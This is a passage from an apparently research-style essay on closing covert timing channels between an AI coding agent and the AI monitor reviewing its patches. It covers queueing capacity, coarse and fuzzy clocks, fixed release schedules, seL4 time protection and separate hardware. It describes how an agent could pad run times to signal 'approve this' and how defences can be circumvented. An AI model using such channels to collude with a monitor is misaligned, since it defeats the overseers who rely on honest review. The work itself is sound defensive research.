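Suppose the code under review sends requests to a service that handles an average of ten per second, and the monitor can see when each request finishes. The code can then signal at most about 5.3 bits per second through the timing, or about 210 bits over a forty-second run. A single noisy total in the half-second example carries 0.11 bits.

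Anantharam and Verdú also found that exponential service is the worst case for the sender. Every other pattern of independent service times with the same average has at least as much capacity, because no other random delay with that average is as unpredictable (step 2). So a company that relies on the natural randomness of such a server leaves the sender at least half a bit per average service time. Slower service lowers the rate. *Robust decoding for timing channels* (Sundaresan and Verdú, 2000) considered a server that deliberately adds delays, and showed that a rate of μ₁μ₂/(μ₁ + μ₂) × 1/e nats per second is still achievable, where 1/μ₁ is the average service time and 1/μ₂ is the maximum average added delay. When the two are equal, this is half the original rate.

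The conclusion also holds when time advances in discrete steps. *Timing Channel* (2016) gives a formula for the capacity of a queue in which at most one packet can finish in each time slot. If a waiting packet has a 50% chance of finishing in any slot, the formula gives a maximum of about 0.32 bits per slot.

The other users could close Millen's channel because its switch has only two positions. When the number of their flips is as likely to be odd as even, the switch is equally likely to end up on or off, whatever the sender does. A sender that controls timing, however, can lengthen the gaps until they stand out from the noise. How much a carrier can convey despite noise therefore depends on whether something limits the size of the signal. A hard limit on run time caps padding, for example, but ordinary load on the host doesn't.

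The queue model needs many timed events, so it is of little use for a monitor that sees only one total. The sender doesn't have to control when requests arrive. Ferrante, Quek and Win, in *Timing Capacity of Queues with Random Arrival and Modified Service Times*, found the same μ/e limit when packets arrive at random and the sender can only delay each one after service. This resembles a patched web service that delays its replies to the monitor's requests. Their result assumes a queue of unlimited length, which real systems don't have. Sundaresan and Verdú (2006), in *Capacity of Queues Via Point-Process Channels*, studied arrangements closer to a cloud platform, such as several servers or queues feeding one another, and reported that the capacities of these arrangements were still unknown.

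The agent can't see how its packets fare, but Anantharam and Verdú proved that such feedback doesn't raise the capacity when service times are exponential. *Bits Through Queues With Feedback* (Aptel and Tchamkerten, 2017) showed that it can help with other service-time distributions, such as one spread evenly between zero and a maximum. The agent's ignorance of the sandbox is a bigger handicap. Sundaresan and Verdú's receiver can decode at μ/e without knowing how the delays are distributed, but they assume that whoever chooses the code does know. Their receiver also has to compare what it observed with every possible message, and the number of messages grows exponentially with the length of the transmission.

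### What capacity leaves out

Aptel and Tchamkerten define capacity as the highest rate at which information can be sent while the chance of error shrinks towards zero as the transmission gets longer. Reaching that rate requires ideal coding, which spreads each part of the message over many symbols so that a few errors don't corrupt it. The sender and receiver must also share the code in advance.

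Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú (2010), in *Channel Coding Rate in the Finite Blocklength Regime*, worked out how much a shorter transmission loses. The best rate over n uses of a channel, with a chance ε of getting the message wrong, is close to

C − √(V/n) × Q⁻¹(ε),

where V measures how much the channel's behaviour varies from use to use, and Q⁻¹ reverses the Q function above. The loss shrinks only with the square root of n, so it is serious for short messages.

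For the half-second example, V is about 0.29. If the code sent a new symbol in each run, sending a 512-bit encryption key, Millen's example of a valuable secret, would take about 4,700 runs based on capacity alone. With a 1% chance of error allowed, the formula gives about 5,600 runs, so capacity alone gives a fair estimate.

Capacity underestimates how many runs it takes to send one bit reliably. Even a monitor that averages the exact durations needs 22 runs of the same patch to get the error down to 1%, whereas dividing one bit by the capacity of 0.11 bits per run gives about nine.

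But the signal may not have to be reliable to influence the monitor. If padded and unpadded patches were equally likely beforehand, one run moves the odds to about 69:31, which could change a close verdict. A rate in bits also doesn't measure what the bits mean, and in a code review one bit is enough to convey "approve this".

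## Blurring the measurements with noise and coarse clocks

A receiver can't read a timing channel without measuring time, so one way to close the channel is to make its measurements less accurate. The company operating the sandbox can give the monitor a coarser clock, add random error to its readings, or delay results so that their arrival shows less about when the work finished. The monitor then can't tell whether the agent's code took forty seconds or forty-four.

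Changing what a clock shows takes only a software update, and a company can do it in the sandboxes it already has. It may also work against channels that nobody has found yet, because they all need a clock at the receiving end. *Trusted Browsers for Uncertain Times* (Kohlbrenner and Shacham, 2016) argued that browser makers were unlikely to succeed by repairing one piece of sensitive code at a time, and proposed degrading every clock instead to reduce the capacity of all timing channels together.

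### Fuzzy time in the VAX security kernel

The idea dates from 1991, when Hu described fuzzy time, a set of techniques that make every clock available to a program noisy. Hu's employer, Digital Equipment Corporation, had built them into the VAX security kernel, a system for running several virtual machines securely on one computer. The main worry was contention for the memory bus, which could be used to send more than 1,000 bits per second.

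As Gray explains it, fuzzy time works like this:

1. The kernel intercepts every event that a program could use as a clock, such as a timer signal, the end of a disk operation or the arrival of data from a device. It holds these events in a buffer.
2. The kernel keeps a clock of its own that ticks at random intervals, 20 milliseconds apart on average. At each tick it delivers everything that has collected in the buffer.
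3. Outgoing requests also wait. A request to a disk leaves at the next tick, and the program gets the reply at the first tick after it arrives.
4. The kernel knows the time of day to the millisecond, but programs see it change only at ticks, and only to the nearest tenth of a second.
5. Each processor has its own random ticks, so a sender on one processor doesn't know when a receiver on another gets its ticks.

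The receiver can now take about 50 readings a second instead of 1,000. The sender could try to compensate by using more than two levels of traffic, but sixteen levels carry only four times as much information per reading as two, and Hu found that the randomness made most such schemes impractical. The sender also has to hold each signal for longer because it can't tell when the receiver has read it.

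Hu reported that the channel's rate fell below ten bits per second. When Gray asked where this figure came from, the developers said they had written a sender and a receiver and timed them on the real system. A test like that gives only a lower bound on capacity. Gray tried to calculate the true capacity and couldn't, because even a tenth of a second of signalling allows 2¹⁰⁰ different sequences, and the calculation has to find the best way to choose among all of them. Trostle (1993) modelled a fuzzy-time system with the same 20-millisecond ticks and predicted a covert channel of roughly 50 bits per second. This may not be the channel Hu measured, but the prediction supports Gray's doubt about relying on the developers' own attempts.

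Fuzzy time used 5–6% of the processor on benchmarks that ran several programs at once. Gray pointed out that nobody had analysed its effect on response times, which could be worse for databases and other programs that often wait on disks. The kernel also needed so many random numbers that its designers settled for lower-quality ones. Anyone who could predict the ticks, or reconstruct them later, could remove much of the noise. Gray proposed leaving programs with accurate clocks and switching the bus at random between a secure mode and an insecure one, which let a designer calculate how much channel capacity a given slowdown would remove.

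Fuzzy time would hardly affect the four seconds of padding in the example review, because Hu chose the clock's coarseness to hide signals that lasted about a millisecond, and the agent's padding lasts thousands of times longer. Rounding times to a tenth of a second instead of a hundredth reduces the possible readings between 40 and 44 seconds from 401 to 41, so the most information one reading can carry falls from about 8.6 bits to about 5.4. Making a clock ten times coarser never removes more than about 3.3 bits from a reading.

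### Browser clocks

*Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen* (Vattikonda, Das and Shacham, 2011) applies Hu's idea to cloud computing. It examines removing precise timers from the Xen hypervisor so that one customer can't spy on another through the cache. Browser makers had a similar problem, because a browser runs code from any website its user visits. Before 2018, Chrome and Firefox rounded the most precise clock available to that code to 5 microseconds. Tor Browser, which puts privacy ahead of convenience, rounded it to 100 milliseconds.

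In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a class of attacks on processors that save time by guessing which instructions will come next. Running the guessed instructions leaves traces in the cache, and a program with a precise enough clock can recover secrets from those traces. Browser makers responded by coarsening their clocks further and adding jitter, or random error. Microsoft Edge, for example, increased its clock's step from 5 microseconds to 20 and added up to 20 microseconds of jitter.

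Jitter is added because a clock that is only rounded still ticks at precise times. A program can repeat a small piece of work from the end of an event until the clock next changes, then use the number of repetitions to work out how far into the step the event ended. Kohlbrenner and Shacham used techniques like this to raise the effective resolution of degraded clocks by two orders of magnitude, which would reduce 100-microsecond steps to about one microsecond.

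Jitter hides the exact position of the ticks, but if each reading gets fresh jitter, a program can average it out by repeating the measurement. *Deterministic Browser* (2017) objects that such defences only make an attack take longer. For a browser, the extra time can be trivial. Suppose jitter gives each measurement a spread of 10 microseconds, and a program has to detect a difference of a tenth of a microsecond with a 1% chance of error. It needs about 216,000 measurements, which take about two seconds at 10 microseconds each.

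The same number of forty-second test runs would take a hundred days. So fresh noise can work much better in a code review than in a browser, if the signal is small compared with the noise and the company limits how often the monitor can run the tests. But the agent can make its signal larger, which a website looking for traces in the cache usually can't do.

### Clocks that a program builds for itself

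A program can measure time without an official clock by using anything that happens at a steady rate. It can count the repetitions of a loop, or have one thread count while another does the work to be timed. In a browser, it can watch an animation or the subtitles of a video, which can change every millisecond. Kohlbrenner and Shacham tested several of these implicit clocks in browsers.

Threads that share memory make particularly good clocks, because one thread can keep a count that another reads at any moment. After the Spectre disclosure, browser makers switched off shared memory for websites and coarsened the official clocks. They later restored shared memory for pages that the browser isolates from other sites, so they soon stopped relying on poor clocks alone.

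Kohlbrenner and Shacham proposed a browser called Fermata in which every source of timing would pass through a layer that blurs it, as in the VAX kernel. They also built Fuzzyfox, a version of Firefox that does part of this. Firefox's developers later added Fuzzyfox to the main browser as an option. In November 2020, a developer signing as tom proposed its removal in *Intent to Remove*, a message to a Tor mailing list. The option slowed the browser and sometimes made it jerky, and shared memory still gave a precise timer. Its removal suggests that blurring every clock in a browser takes enough effort for a large software project to put off, but it doesn't show that the approach can't work, since the developers never finished testing it.

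Timing measurements are harder to blur in a code sandbox than in a browser tab, because the sandbox runs ordinary programs in many languages, usually with several threads, and the monitor can write more programs. The signal may also be large enough to measure with a poor clock. For example, a counting loop accurate to a few percent can distinguish 40 seconds from 44, a 10% difference. The company could look for such loops in the monitor's commands, but loops that count repetitions are common in test code.

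### A clock that stands still

Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs small programs for many customers on shared servers, stops the clock while a program is computing. The clock shows the time of the last input or output, so a program that reads it before and after a long calculation gets the same time twice. Workers also doesn't let programs run threads that share memory, so one thread can't act as a clock for another.

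Repeating the measurement doesn't help, because every reading is zero, with no random error to average out. But the clock catches up at the next input or output, so a program can time a calculation by making one network request before it and another after it. Or a computer elsewhere can time the program's reply. Both measurements include network jitter, which hides differences of nanoseconds but not of seconds.

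The date library's tests mostly compute, so under such a clock the test program might print that all 200 took 0.00 seconds. But if the tests read files or write logs, the clock moves each time, so the company would have to stop it for the whole run to hide the duration. If the clock then catches up before the monitor's next command, the monitor can find the duration by subtracting the earlier time from the later one. The company could avoid this by starting every command at the same invented time. However, a test that waits for two seconds to pass will never finish on a stopped clock.

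### Releasing results at fixed times

Changing the sandbox's clock does not change the delay before the tool answers. The company can hide how long the tool took by padding the delay, which means holding a finished result until a time it chose in advance. *Plugging Side-Channel Leaks with Timing Information Flow Control* (2012) proposes pacing queues, which release outputs on a schedule, as one of two tools for controlling timing leaks in clouds.

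In the example review, the company could return every result after sixty seconds. Runs of forty and forty-four seconds would then look identical from outside. Running them again would produce the same delay, so the monitor couldn't recover the difference by averaging. Each review would take up to twenty seconds longer, which is probably acceptable when a human engineer may not look at the patch for an hour.

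But some honest patches will need more than sixty seconds. If the company cuts these off and reports a timeout, each run can still carry one bit. If it allows later release times of 70, 80 and 90 seconds, the agent can choose among four times, and each run can carry two bits. The capacity depends on how many release times the agent can reach, so a few widely spaced times are safer than many close together.

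Fixed release times can also leak finer timing when the tests finish close to one of them. If the tests take 59.9 seconds on average, ordinary noise will push some runs past the minute. A monitor that repeats the run can use the fraction that finish late to estimate the average much more precisely than to the nearest ten seconds. The company can reduce this problem by limiting repeat runs. It should also consider what the machine does while it holds the finished result. If the processor goes idle at forty seconds, another program on the same host may speed up, which would reveal when the work ended.

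### Predictive mitigation

A company may not know in advance how long to wait before releasing a program's output. Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, showed how to keep the information in output times under any chosen limit without knowing how the program works, though their method slows the system.

Their mitigator sits between a program and whoever receives its outputs. It predicts when each output will be ready and releases the output at that time. While the predictions hold, the timing follows a schedule that the receiver could have worked out for itself. When an output isn't ready in time, the mitigator switches to a slower schedule, and the receiver learns something from the timing only when this happens.

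In a simple version, each miss doubles the interval between outputs. For a steady stream of outputs, the limit on leakage follows from counting the misses:

1. Measure time in units of the first interval. The first miss takes at least one unit, the second at least two more and the third at least four more, so N misses take at least 2ᴺ − 1 units.
2. In T units of time there can therefore be at most log₂(T + 1) misses.
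3. Each miss happens at one of at most T scheduled times, or not at all. Saying which takes at most log₂(T + 1) bits.
4. The misses together carry at most [log₂(T + 1)]² bits.

If the first interval is one second, the limit is about 140 bits after an hour and about 270 after a day. The limit less than doubles over that time, whereas a channel with a steady rate would leak 24 times as much in a day as in an hour. The limit also holds however clever the sender and receiver are, while a cleverer pair might exceed the rate Hu measured.

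A code review returns one result per run, so the gain comes from carrying the schedule over from one review to the next. Suppose the company releases results after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 minutes, every patch finishes within 16, and the monitor runs each patch once. If the schedule restarts at one minute for every review, the agent can choose among five release times, so each review can carry up to 2.3 bits and 1,000 reviews can carry about 2,300. If the schedule carries over and never speeds up after a miss, the release time can rise only four times in total. This allows about 42 billion possible sequences of release times over the 1,000 reviews, so the delays can carry only about 35 bits.

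A single patch that takes nine minutes would make every later review wait sixteen minutes, and an agent could write one by accident. The company would probably want to reset the schedule now and then, and each reset would let the agent use the channel again.

### Noise that stays the same for each program

Adding fresh noise to each run fails when the monitor can repeat the run often enough. The company could instead calculate a random-looking delay from the program's text and a secret key. The same program would then get the same delay every time, so the monitor would learn nothing more about the delay by running it again.

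If the agent signals with four seconds of padding, and each patch gets a fixed random delay with a standard deviation of four seconds, the monitor misreads the signal 31% of the time, no matter if it runs the patch once or a thousand times. Fresh noise on each run would need a standard deviation of forty seconds to produce the same error rate over a hundred runs. Fixed noise therefore gives the same protection with much less noise, but the monitor has ways to get around it.

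Changing the program slightly, for example by adding a comment or renaming a variable, would produce a new delay, so the monitor could average over many trivially different copies. The company can remove comments and standardise names before calculating the delay, but there are endless other ways to write the same program.

The company could instead use one delay for the whole review, so that editing a program doesn't change its delay. The monitor could then time the library with and without the patch and subtract one duration from the other, which cancels the delay and leaves the padding. If the delay depends closely on the program's text, the monitor can average it out over edited versions. Since no choice of what to tie the delay to prevents both averaging and subtraction, the company would also need to limit how many different programs the monitor can time in one review.

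The agent can also repeat its message in different patches. Each patch has its own delay, so averaging across patches works even though averaging across runs doesn't.

Fixed noise doesn't hide contention signals. If another program slows the tests on some runs but not others, the added delay is the same every time, so the differences between runs come through unchanged. A company worried about both types of signal would have to add fresh noise too. It also has to keep the key secret because, as Gray pointed out about random ticks, somebody who knows the noise can subtract it.

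### The three places where the monitor can read a duration

The methods differ in which of the monitor's three reading points they cover:

| Method | Tool's report | Clock inside the sandbox | Delay before the tool answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse clock | Hides differences smaller than the step | Blurs printed times; a counting loop may still work | No effect |
| Fresh noise | Hides small signals until the monitor averages enough runs | The same, if the system alters every clock; a counting loop may escape it | Works only as a real delay; repeated runs average it out |
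| Clock that stands still | Shows no elapsed time if the tool uses this clock | Hides pure computing time; input and output need separate treatment | No effect |
| Fixed release time | Works if the report gives the release time, not the finishing time | No effect, because the code reads the clock before the release | Hides the duration of runs that finish on time |
| Predictive mitigation | As for a fixed release time | No effect | Limits what late results can carry |
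| Noise fixed per program | Repeating the same program doesn't remove it | Works only if the system alters every clock | Works as a real delay; edited copies get new delays |

No single measure closes all three, so the company has to combine several. It could leave the duration out of the tool's report, stop the clock inside the sandbox, and return every result after sixty seconds. That would hide the original four-second signal, unless the monitor builds its own clock or a patch takes longer than sixty seconds.

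If the company adds noise to the total duration but leaves exact times for the 200 tests, the monitor can add them up. Noise and coarse clocks don't change the reported peak memory, so the company would have to round or remove that separately. All of these changes also deprive an honest monitor of the exact figures.

### What agent systems did in 2025 and 2026

*Whisper Leak* (2025) tested noise as a defense for commercial language-model services. An eavesdropper can use the sizes and timing of encrypted packets to pick out conversations on a chosen topic. The paper scored these attacks by combining the share of target conversations the eavesdropper finds with the share of its guesses that are right, where 100% is perfect. Inserting fake packets at random intervals reduced the score from 98.1% to 93.3% in one test, and adding random text to vary the packet sizes reduced it from 97.5% to 92.9%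 in another.

These results come from a model that was especially vulnerable and especially hard to defend, so other models may do better. But the services leaked information unintentionally, and the same noise would be less effective against a sender cooperating with the receiver. The paper preferred fake packets to sending at a constant rate because they don't slow the user's text.

In 2026, Metere tested timing defences for an agent's outgoing messages. Rounding the sending times left about a fifth of the channel open, while releasing messages at a fixed pace left no measurable information in the gaps between them. The system also adds random delays, which Metere treats as a low-overhead addition to fixed pacing, not a replacement for it.

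The company behind the system tested it on encoders it had written itself, with only 20 trials for each result, so Gray's caution about Hu's measurements applies here too. The fixed pace also works best when a sender produces messages faster than the system releases them. If a sender stays silent for several release times, it leaves a visible gap unless the system fills it with dummy messages, which it doesn't do by default. The padding in the example review would create such a gap by delaying one result.

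In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose an operating system that collects agents' outside requests into fixed time windows and pads their outputs to fixed sizes. It would also control programs' turns on the processor to make signalling through the schedule harder. The design is conceptual, and they do not measure how well it closes timing channels. They accept that some channels would remain and aim to make them slow enough to monitor.

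Their list of functions available to an agent includes one that runs unit tests and one that returns a trusted time. A monitor in such a system could ask for the time before and after the tests. The fixed windows wouldn't prevent this unless they also covered requests for the time or the system returned only a coarse time. Another function returns the agent's resource budget, which might reveal how much the tests used.

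*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) goes further and returns no clock reading or step count through its interface. It protects an agent's long-term memory from planted content. If the agent reads a clock through a tool, the system stores the reading as untrusted, and the protected model can't see it unless a user or another model confirms it. Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT against planted memories and checked its main single-user proofs by machine. They didn't test it against timing channels, and their proofs don't cover delays in real time.

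A review system built this way would also treat the test output as untrusted, and someone would have to confirm it before the monitor could read it. That person would see 200 passes and a run time of 44 seconds, which looks like an ordinary test report.

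## Separating the hardware each side uses

Coarse clocks and noise make the interference between two programs harder to measure but don't remove it. Gernot Heiser, Yuval Yarom, Qian Ge and others want to prevent the interference. If the agent's programs can't change how fast the monitor's tests run, the monitor can't learn anything about the agent's activity from the tests' timing, even with a perfect clock. Ge and colleagues judged that keeping real time from the program receiving the signal is infeasible except in extremely constrained settings.

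This approach is called time protection, by analogy with memory protection, which operating systems use to stop one program from reading another's data. The operating system sorts programs into domains, and programs may affect each other's speed only if they are in the same domain. The operating system enforces this without the programs' help, which matters in a code review because an agent and a monitor that were using a channel would have no reason to help close it.

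The operating system can either divide a piece of shared hardware so that each domain always has its own part, or let the domains take turns, resetting the hardware between turns. Taking turns doesn't work for hardware that both domains use at the same time.

### How time protection works

The operating system starts by dividing the large caches. The place where data can sit in such a cache depends on its physical memory address, and the operating system decides which addresses each program gets. It can therefore sort memory into groups, known as colours, that never compete for the same part of the cache, and give each domain its own colours. The number of colours is

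S / (w × P),

where S is the size of the cache, w is the number of places in which any one piece of data can sit, and P is the size of the pages in which the operating system hands out memory. On the Intel processor that Ge and colleagues tested, the second-level cache holds 256 kibibytes, w is 8 and a page is 4 kibibytes, which gives eight colours. The smaller first-level data cache inside each core holds 32 kibibytes, which gives only one, so the operating system can't divide it.

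Under this scheme, two domains can't share any physical memory, not even a read-only copy of a file. Two sandboxes that start from the same image would each need their own copy of it. This uses more memory but removes the shared copy that the page-cache channel depends on.

The next step is to give each domain its own copy of the kernel, the central part of the operating system. Programs in every domain call on the kernel, and its code and data also take up space in the cache. Ge and colleagues showed that a shared kernel is enough to create a channel between two programs, even when the cache is divided between them. In their test, the sender made one of three kinds of request to the kernel, or none, and the receiver looked for the effect on the kernel's part of the cache. The receiver got 0.79 bits every two milliseconds, or 395 bits per second. With separate kernels, it got 0.0006 bits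 per reading, and the researchers regard a channel that small as closed or negligible.

The operating system can't divide the first-level caches, a core's record of recent address translations, or the history the core uses to predict which instructions come next, so it clears them whenever the core switches from one domain to another. On the Intel machine this took at most 27 microseconds, compared with about 520 for emptying every cache.

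Clearing a cache takes longer if it holds a lot of modified data, because the processor has to write that data back to memory first. A sender can therefore vary how long the switch between domains takes, and on an Arm machine this gave the receiver 1.4 bits per reading. The last step is to pad the switch to a constant length by making the kernel wait until a fixed time has passed before it lets the next domain run. Ge and colleagues set that time to 58.8 microseconds on the Intel machine and 62.5 microseconds on the Arm machine.

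The kernel must also close two smaller leaks when it switches domains. The kernel copies still share a little data, and the time it takes to access that data must not depend on what the previous domain did. A program can set a timer to interrupt the other domain during its turn, so the kernel holds back each domain's interrupts until that domain is running.

### Remaining leakage and cost

Ge and colleagues built time protection into an experimental version of seL4, a small kernel for systems that need strong security, and tested it on an Intel Core i7-4700 and an Arm Cortex-A9. For each part of the processor, they ran a sender and a receiver that took turns on one core, and estimated how much information the receiver got from each reading, in millibits (thousandths of a bit).

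Random variation makes even a closed channel appear to carry some information. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the readings, which destroys any connection with what the sender did, and calculated how large a leak could appear by chance. Only a figure above this threshold is evidence of a real leak. The results for the Intel machine, in millibits, were:

| Part of the processor | Unprotected | Protected | Threshold |
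|---|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| First-level instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Address translations | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
| Branch targets | 1,500 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Branch history | 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |

On the Arm machine, none of the six protected channels exceeded its threshold. On the Intel machine, the instruction cache exceeded its threshold by a negligible amount, but the second-level cache still leaked about 50 millibits. Ge and colleagues attributed this leak to the prefetcher, which loads data that it predicts a program will need. Switching off the data prefetcher reduced the leak to 6.4 millibits, still above the threshold of 4.1.

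Fifty millibits per reading adds up because a receiver can take many readings. At the kernel experiment's pace of one reading every two milliseconds, it comes to about 25 bits per second, or roughly 1,000 bits during a forty-second test run.

With half the cache, most programs in a standard set of benchmarks ran less than 1% slower on the Arm machine and less than 2% slower on the Intel machine. The worst slowdown on the Arm machine was 6.5%. When some of the benchmarks shared a core with a program that constantly probed the caches, full protection slowed them by at most 5.5%. Some ran faster with protection than without it, because the other program could no longer push their data out of the cache.

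These figures leave out what may be the largest loss of performance. Programs on different cores can signal over the memory bus, and Ge and colleagues thought this was probably impossible to prevent with current hardware. To stop a cooperating sender, they therefore assume that only one domain runs at a time on the whole machine. If the agent's work and the monitor's tests took equal turns, forty seconds of testing would take eighty. If the tests used one core out of eight, the other seven would stand idle during the monitor's turns unless it had more work for them. The agent also couldn't hand over unused time, because the monitor would detect that its tests had sped up.

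Ge and colleagues allow domains to run at the same time in a public cloud, but they aim only to prevent side channels in that setting. They don't try to stop two customers from cooperating, because cloud customers can contact the outside world anyway. A company that copied this arrangement for its code reviews would stop one program from spying on another, but wouldn't stop an agent and a monitor from cooperating to signal over the memory bus.

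### A processor instruction for clearing the core

The Intel and Arm processors had no way to clear some of their internal state. The Intel processor couldn't clear its first-level caches without emptying all the others. Ge and colleagues had to fill those caches with other data instead, which works only if the processor replaces old data the way they assumed. The Intel processor dates from 2013, so newer ones may not have all of its faults.

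RISC-V is an open instruction set, so anyone can design a processor for it and add instructions. *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) found that a simple RISC-V processor had the same channels as Intel and Arm processors, with similar capacities. It proposed an instruction, fence.t, that clears the core. Resetting the core's complete state reduced every channel to well below what the researchers could measure, but only marking the cached data as invalid wasn't enough. The full reset took about 320 processor cycles. At a thousand switches a second, a one-gigahertz processor would spend about 0.03% of its time on it.

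In *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022) extended the instruction to guarantee that a switch takes the same time whatever ran before it. Faster processors are harder to clear because they reorder instructions and keep far more internal state. In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) reported full protection on one such processor, the OpenC910, while reducing performance by 1.0%.

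*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes a RISC-V research platform called Cheshire that has the main features the older processors lacked. It can clear the whole core, wait until a set time, and divide its large cache into parts of different sizes that the operating system can clear separately. A company whose sandboxes run on Intel or Arm servers can't get these features from a software update.

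### How far the proofs have got

A proof could rule out signals between any sender and receiver, not only the pairs already tested. The seL4 kernel is a natural candidate because researchers already have a computer-checked proof that it has no storage channels. The seL4 Foundation reports that the proof of isolation now also covers the kernel's code for 64-bit Arm processors, but none of this work covers timing.

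Timing is harder because the duration of a memory access depends on processor details that manufacturers don't reveal. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, avoid needing these details. They collect all the addresses the kernel might touch while working for a domain, without predicting exactly which ones it uses or in what order, and require every one to lie in that domain's part of memory. They then show that no sequence of accesses to those addresses can leave a trace that another domain could observe.

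The result is conditional. It holds if the kernel keeps to the permitted addresses and carries out the switch correctly, and if the hardware and the system meet these requirements:

- The system uses a single core, without hyperthreading (running two programs on one core at the same time).
- An instruction clears all the state inside the core, and the time it takes depends only on that state.
- The operating system can divide the large caches, and activity in one part doesn't affect access times in another.
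- The kernel can wait until a set time, and its designers know the longest a switch can take.
- The domains don't communicate with each other.

Buckley and colleagues leave the memory controller and the connections between processors and memory outside the proof, but their work exposed a flaw in the original design. Ge and colleagues' kernel read all its shared data at each switch to put the data in a known state in the cache. Buckley and colleagues realised that reading the data doesn't guarantee this, because the outcome depends on which old data the cache discards. They found that they could divide almost all of the shared data between the domains, and that the kernel always reads the small remainder in the same order.

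Progress since then has been slow. *seL4 Research Update* (Heiser, October 2022) listed a proof for a simplified model as done and the work of connecting it to seL4's own proofs as in progress. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, September 2026) described the proof for seL4's abstract model, a precise statement of what the kernel should do, as still in progress. The proof for the C code comes after that.

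The delay arose because the researchers had planned to make the model record each address as the kernel touched it, but many existing proofs relied on nothing changing at those points. After some repairs, more than 685 breakages remained. The new plan is to show that the kernel's references never point outside a fixed set of addresses. Two student theses from 2025 worked on parts of the problem. Nair's *Updating L4v invariants to aid time protection proofs* covers the abstract model, and Liang's *Refining seL4's accounting of touched addresses for time protection* covers carrying the result down to C.

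The hardware requirements need checking too. If a switch ever took longer than its padding, the switch's duration could carry information again. Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues (2026) are recalculating the longest time seL4 can take on a 64-bit RISC-V processor, but they still use placeholder figures for instruction speeds. *Granite* (2026) presents a method for proving that a processor's design leaks through timing only what a written contract allows. Its example contract comes from cryptography, though, and differs from the one time protection needs.

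Code review can't fully meet the requirement that domains don't communicate, because the patch has to get from the agent to the monitor. Sison's group is working on one-way transfers, which can leak information back to the sender. When the receiver reads shared memory, it changes what is in the cache, and the sender can detect the change. In the example review, this would let the monitor signal back to the agent. The operating system can avoid the leak by copying the data between separate areas of memory. Sison gives the overhead as 19–34% per page, which would hardly matter for a patch of a dozen lines.

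### What a company can do with the machines it has

A company can run the agent's programs and the monitor's tests on different machines without waiting for new processors or finished proofs. Researchers studying AI coding agents have paid little attention to timing or shared hardware. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) sorts 39 papers into 17 categories, none of which concerns either topic. Rashidi didn't search for timing channels by name, so the survey may have missed some work on them.

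Cloud companies rent out dedicated hosts, which are whole physical machines reserved for one customer. Renting one keeps other customers' code off the machine, but it doesn't separate the agent from the monitor, since both belong to the same customer. The customer has to assign them to different hosts.

The company could keep one group of hosts for agents and another for monitors. That would cost little if there was enough work to fill both. However, a monitor's host would still run code that agents wrote, because running that code is the purpose of the review. If twenty reviews shared a host, one agent's patch could slow the tests in another agent's review. To prevent this, the company would have to run one review at a time on each host and reset the host between reviews.

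If each of the 100,000 pull requests that OpenAI's reviewer handles in a day needed forty seconds on a machine of its own, the tests would keep about 46 machines busy around the clock, compared with three if each machine could run twenty reviews at once. Resetting the machines between reviews would add to this. Ge and colleagues point out that a public cloud couldn't work this way because its business depends on sharing hardware. A company that reviews its own code might well accept the cost of the extra machines, at least for patches to sensitive systems.

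The company can also separate the two in time by running the tests on another machine after the agent has stopped, since a program that isn't running can't compete for hardware. This need not add delay if the agent has to wait for the verdict before continuing. If the agent moves on to another task, the company has to pause it or keep the new task off the monitor's hardware. The company also has to end every background program the agent started. Other copies of the same model may also be running, and any that shared the monitor's machine could interfere.

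If the agent and the monitor have to share a machine at the same time, the company can still weaken the channels between them:

- **Hyperthreads.** Two programs that share a core compete for so many of its parts that the operating system can't divide them all. The company can turn hyperthreading off, which sacrifices some computing power, or use core scheduling, which allows only programs from the same side to share a core at the same time. Core scheduling wastes less, but half of a core may stand idle when that side has only one program to run. It also doesn't clear the core between turns.
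- **Cache allocation.** Some Intel processors can reserve parts of the last-level cache for particular programs. Each side then has less cache, so the slowdown may resemble the few percent that Ge and colleagues measured. The smaller caches inside each core need separate treatment.
- **Memory-bandwidth allocation.** Intel also offers a way to limit how much memory traffic each core can produce. Ge and colleagues note that the limits are only approximate and don't prevent covert channels. A sender can still choose between using its full allowance and using none of it.

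### What separate hardware leaves open

Memory traffic is the strongest reason to use different machines. Dividing the caches wouldn't have stopped Wu and colleagues' memory channel, for example.

Two machines may still share services. Companies often keep a local store of software packages so that sandboxes don't have to download them from the internet. If the agent's sandbox fetched a package earlier, the monitor may get it faster, even after the agent has stopped. A shared disk server can have a similar effect because it keeps recently used files in memory. The company can give the monitor its own package store and storage, or install everything the tests need before they start and then cut off the network. Separate stores take more space, and cutting off the network doesn't suit tests that need to contact an outside service.

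Time protection also doesn't stop a background program that the patch starts in the monitor's own sandbox, because that program belongs to the same domain as the tests. The company can reduce this risk by ending all leftover programs between commands or by using a fresh sandbox for each command.

The padded date function still takes four extra seconds on any machine, even one started a week after the agent has stopped. Buckley and colleagues exclude such cases because an operating system can't be responsible for delays caused by a program's own algorithm.

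Separation can even make this kind of signal clearer by removing noise. In the earlier example with half a second of padding, a quiet machine that cut the noise to a tenth of a second would reduce the monitor's error rate from 31% to about 0.6% and increase the information each run carries from 0.11 to about 0.95 bits.

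## Making execution deterministic or replaying a recording

Separate machines sit idle when the side they serve has no work. Bryan Ford, Amittai Aviram and others have argued for deterministic execution as a defence, which means running a program so that the same code and input always give the same result, including every clock reading the program takes. Programs can then share hardware and slow each other down, but they can't detect the slowdown. If a program sharing the hardware can't change anything the monitor's tests observe, it can't send them a message.

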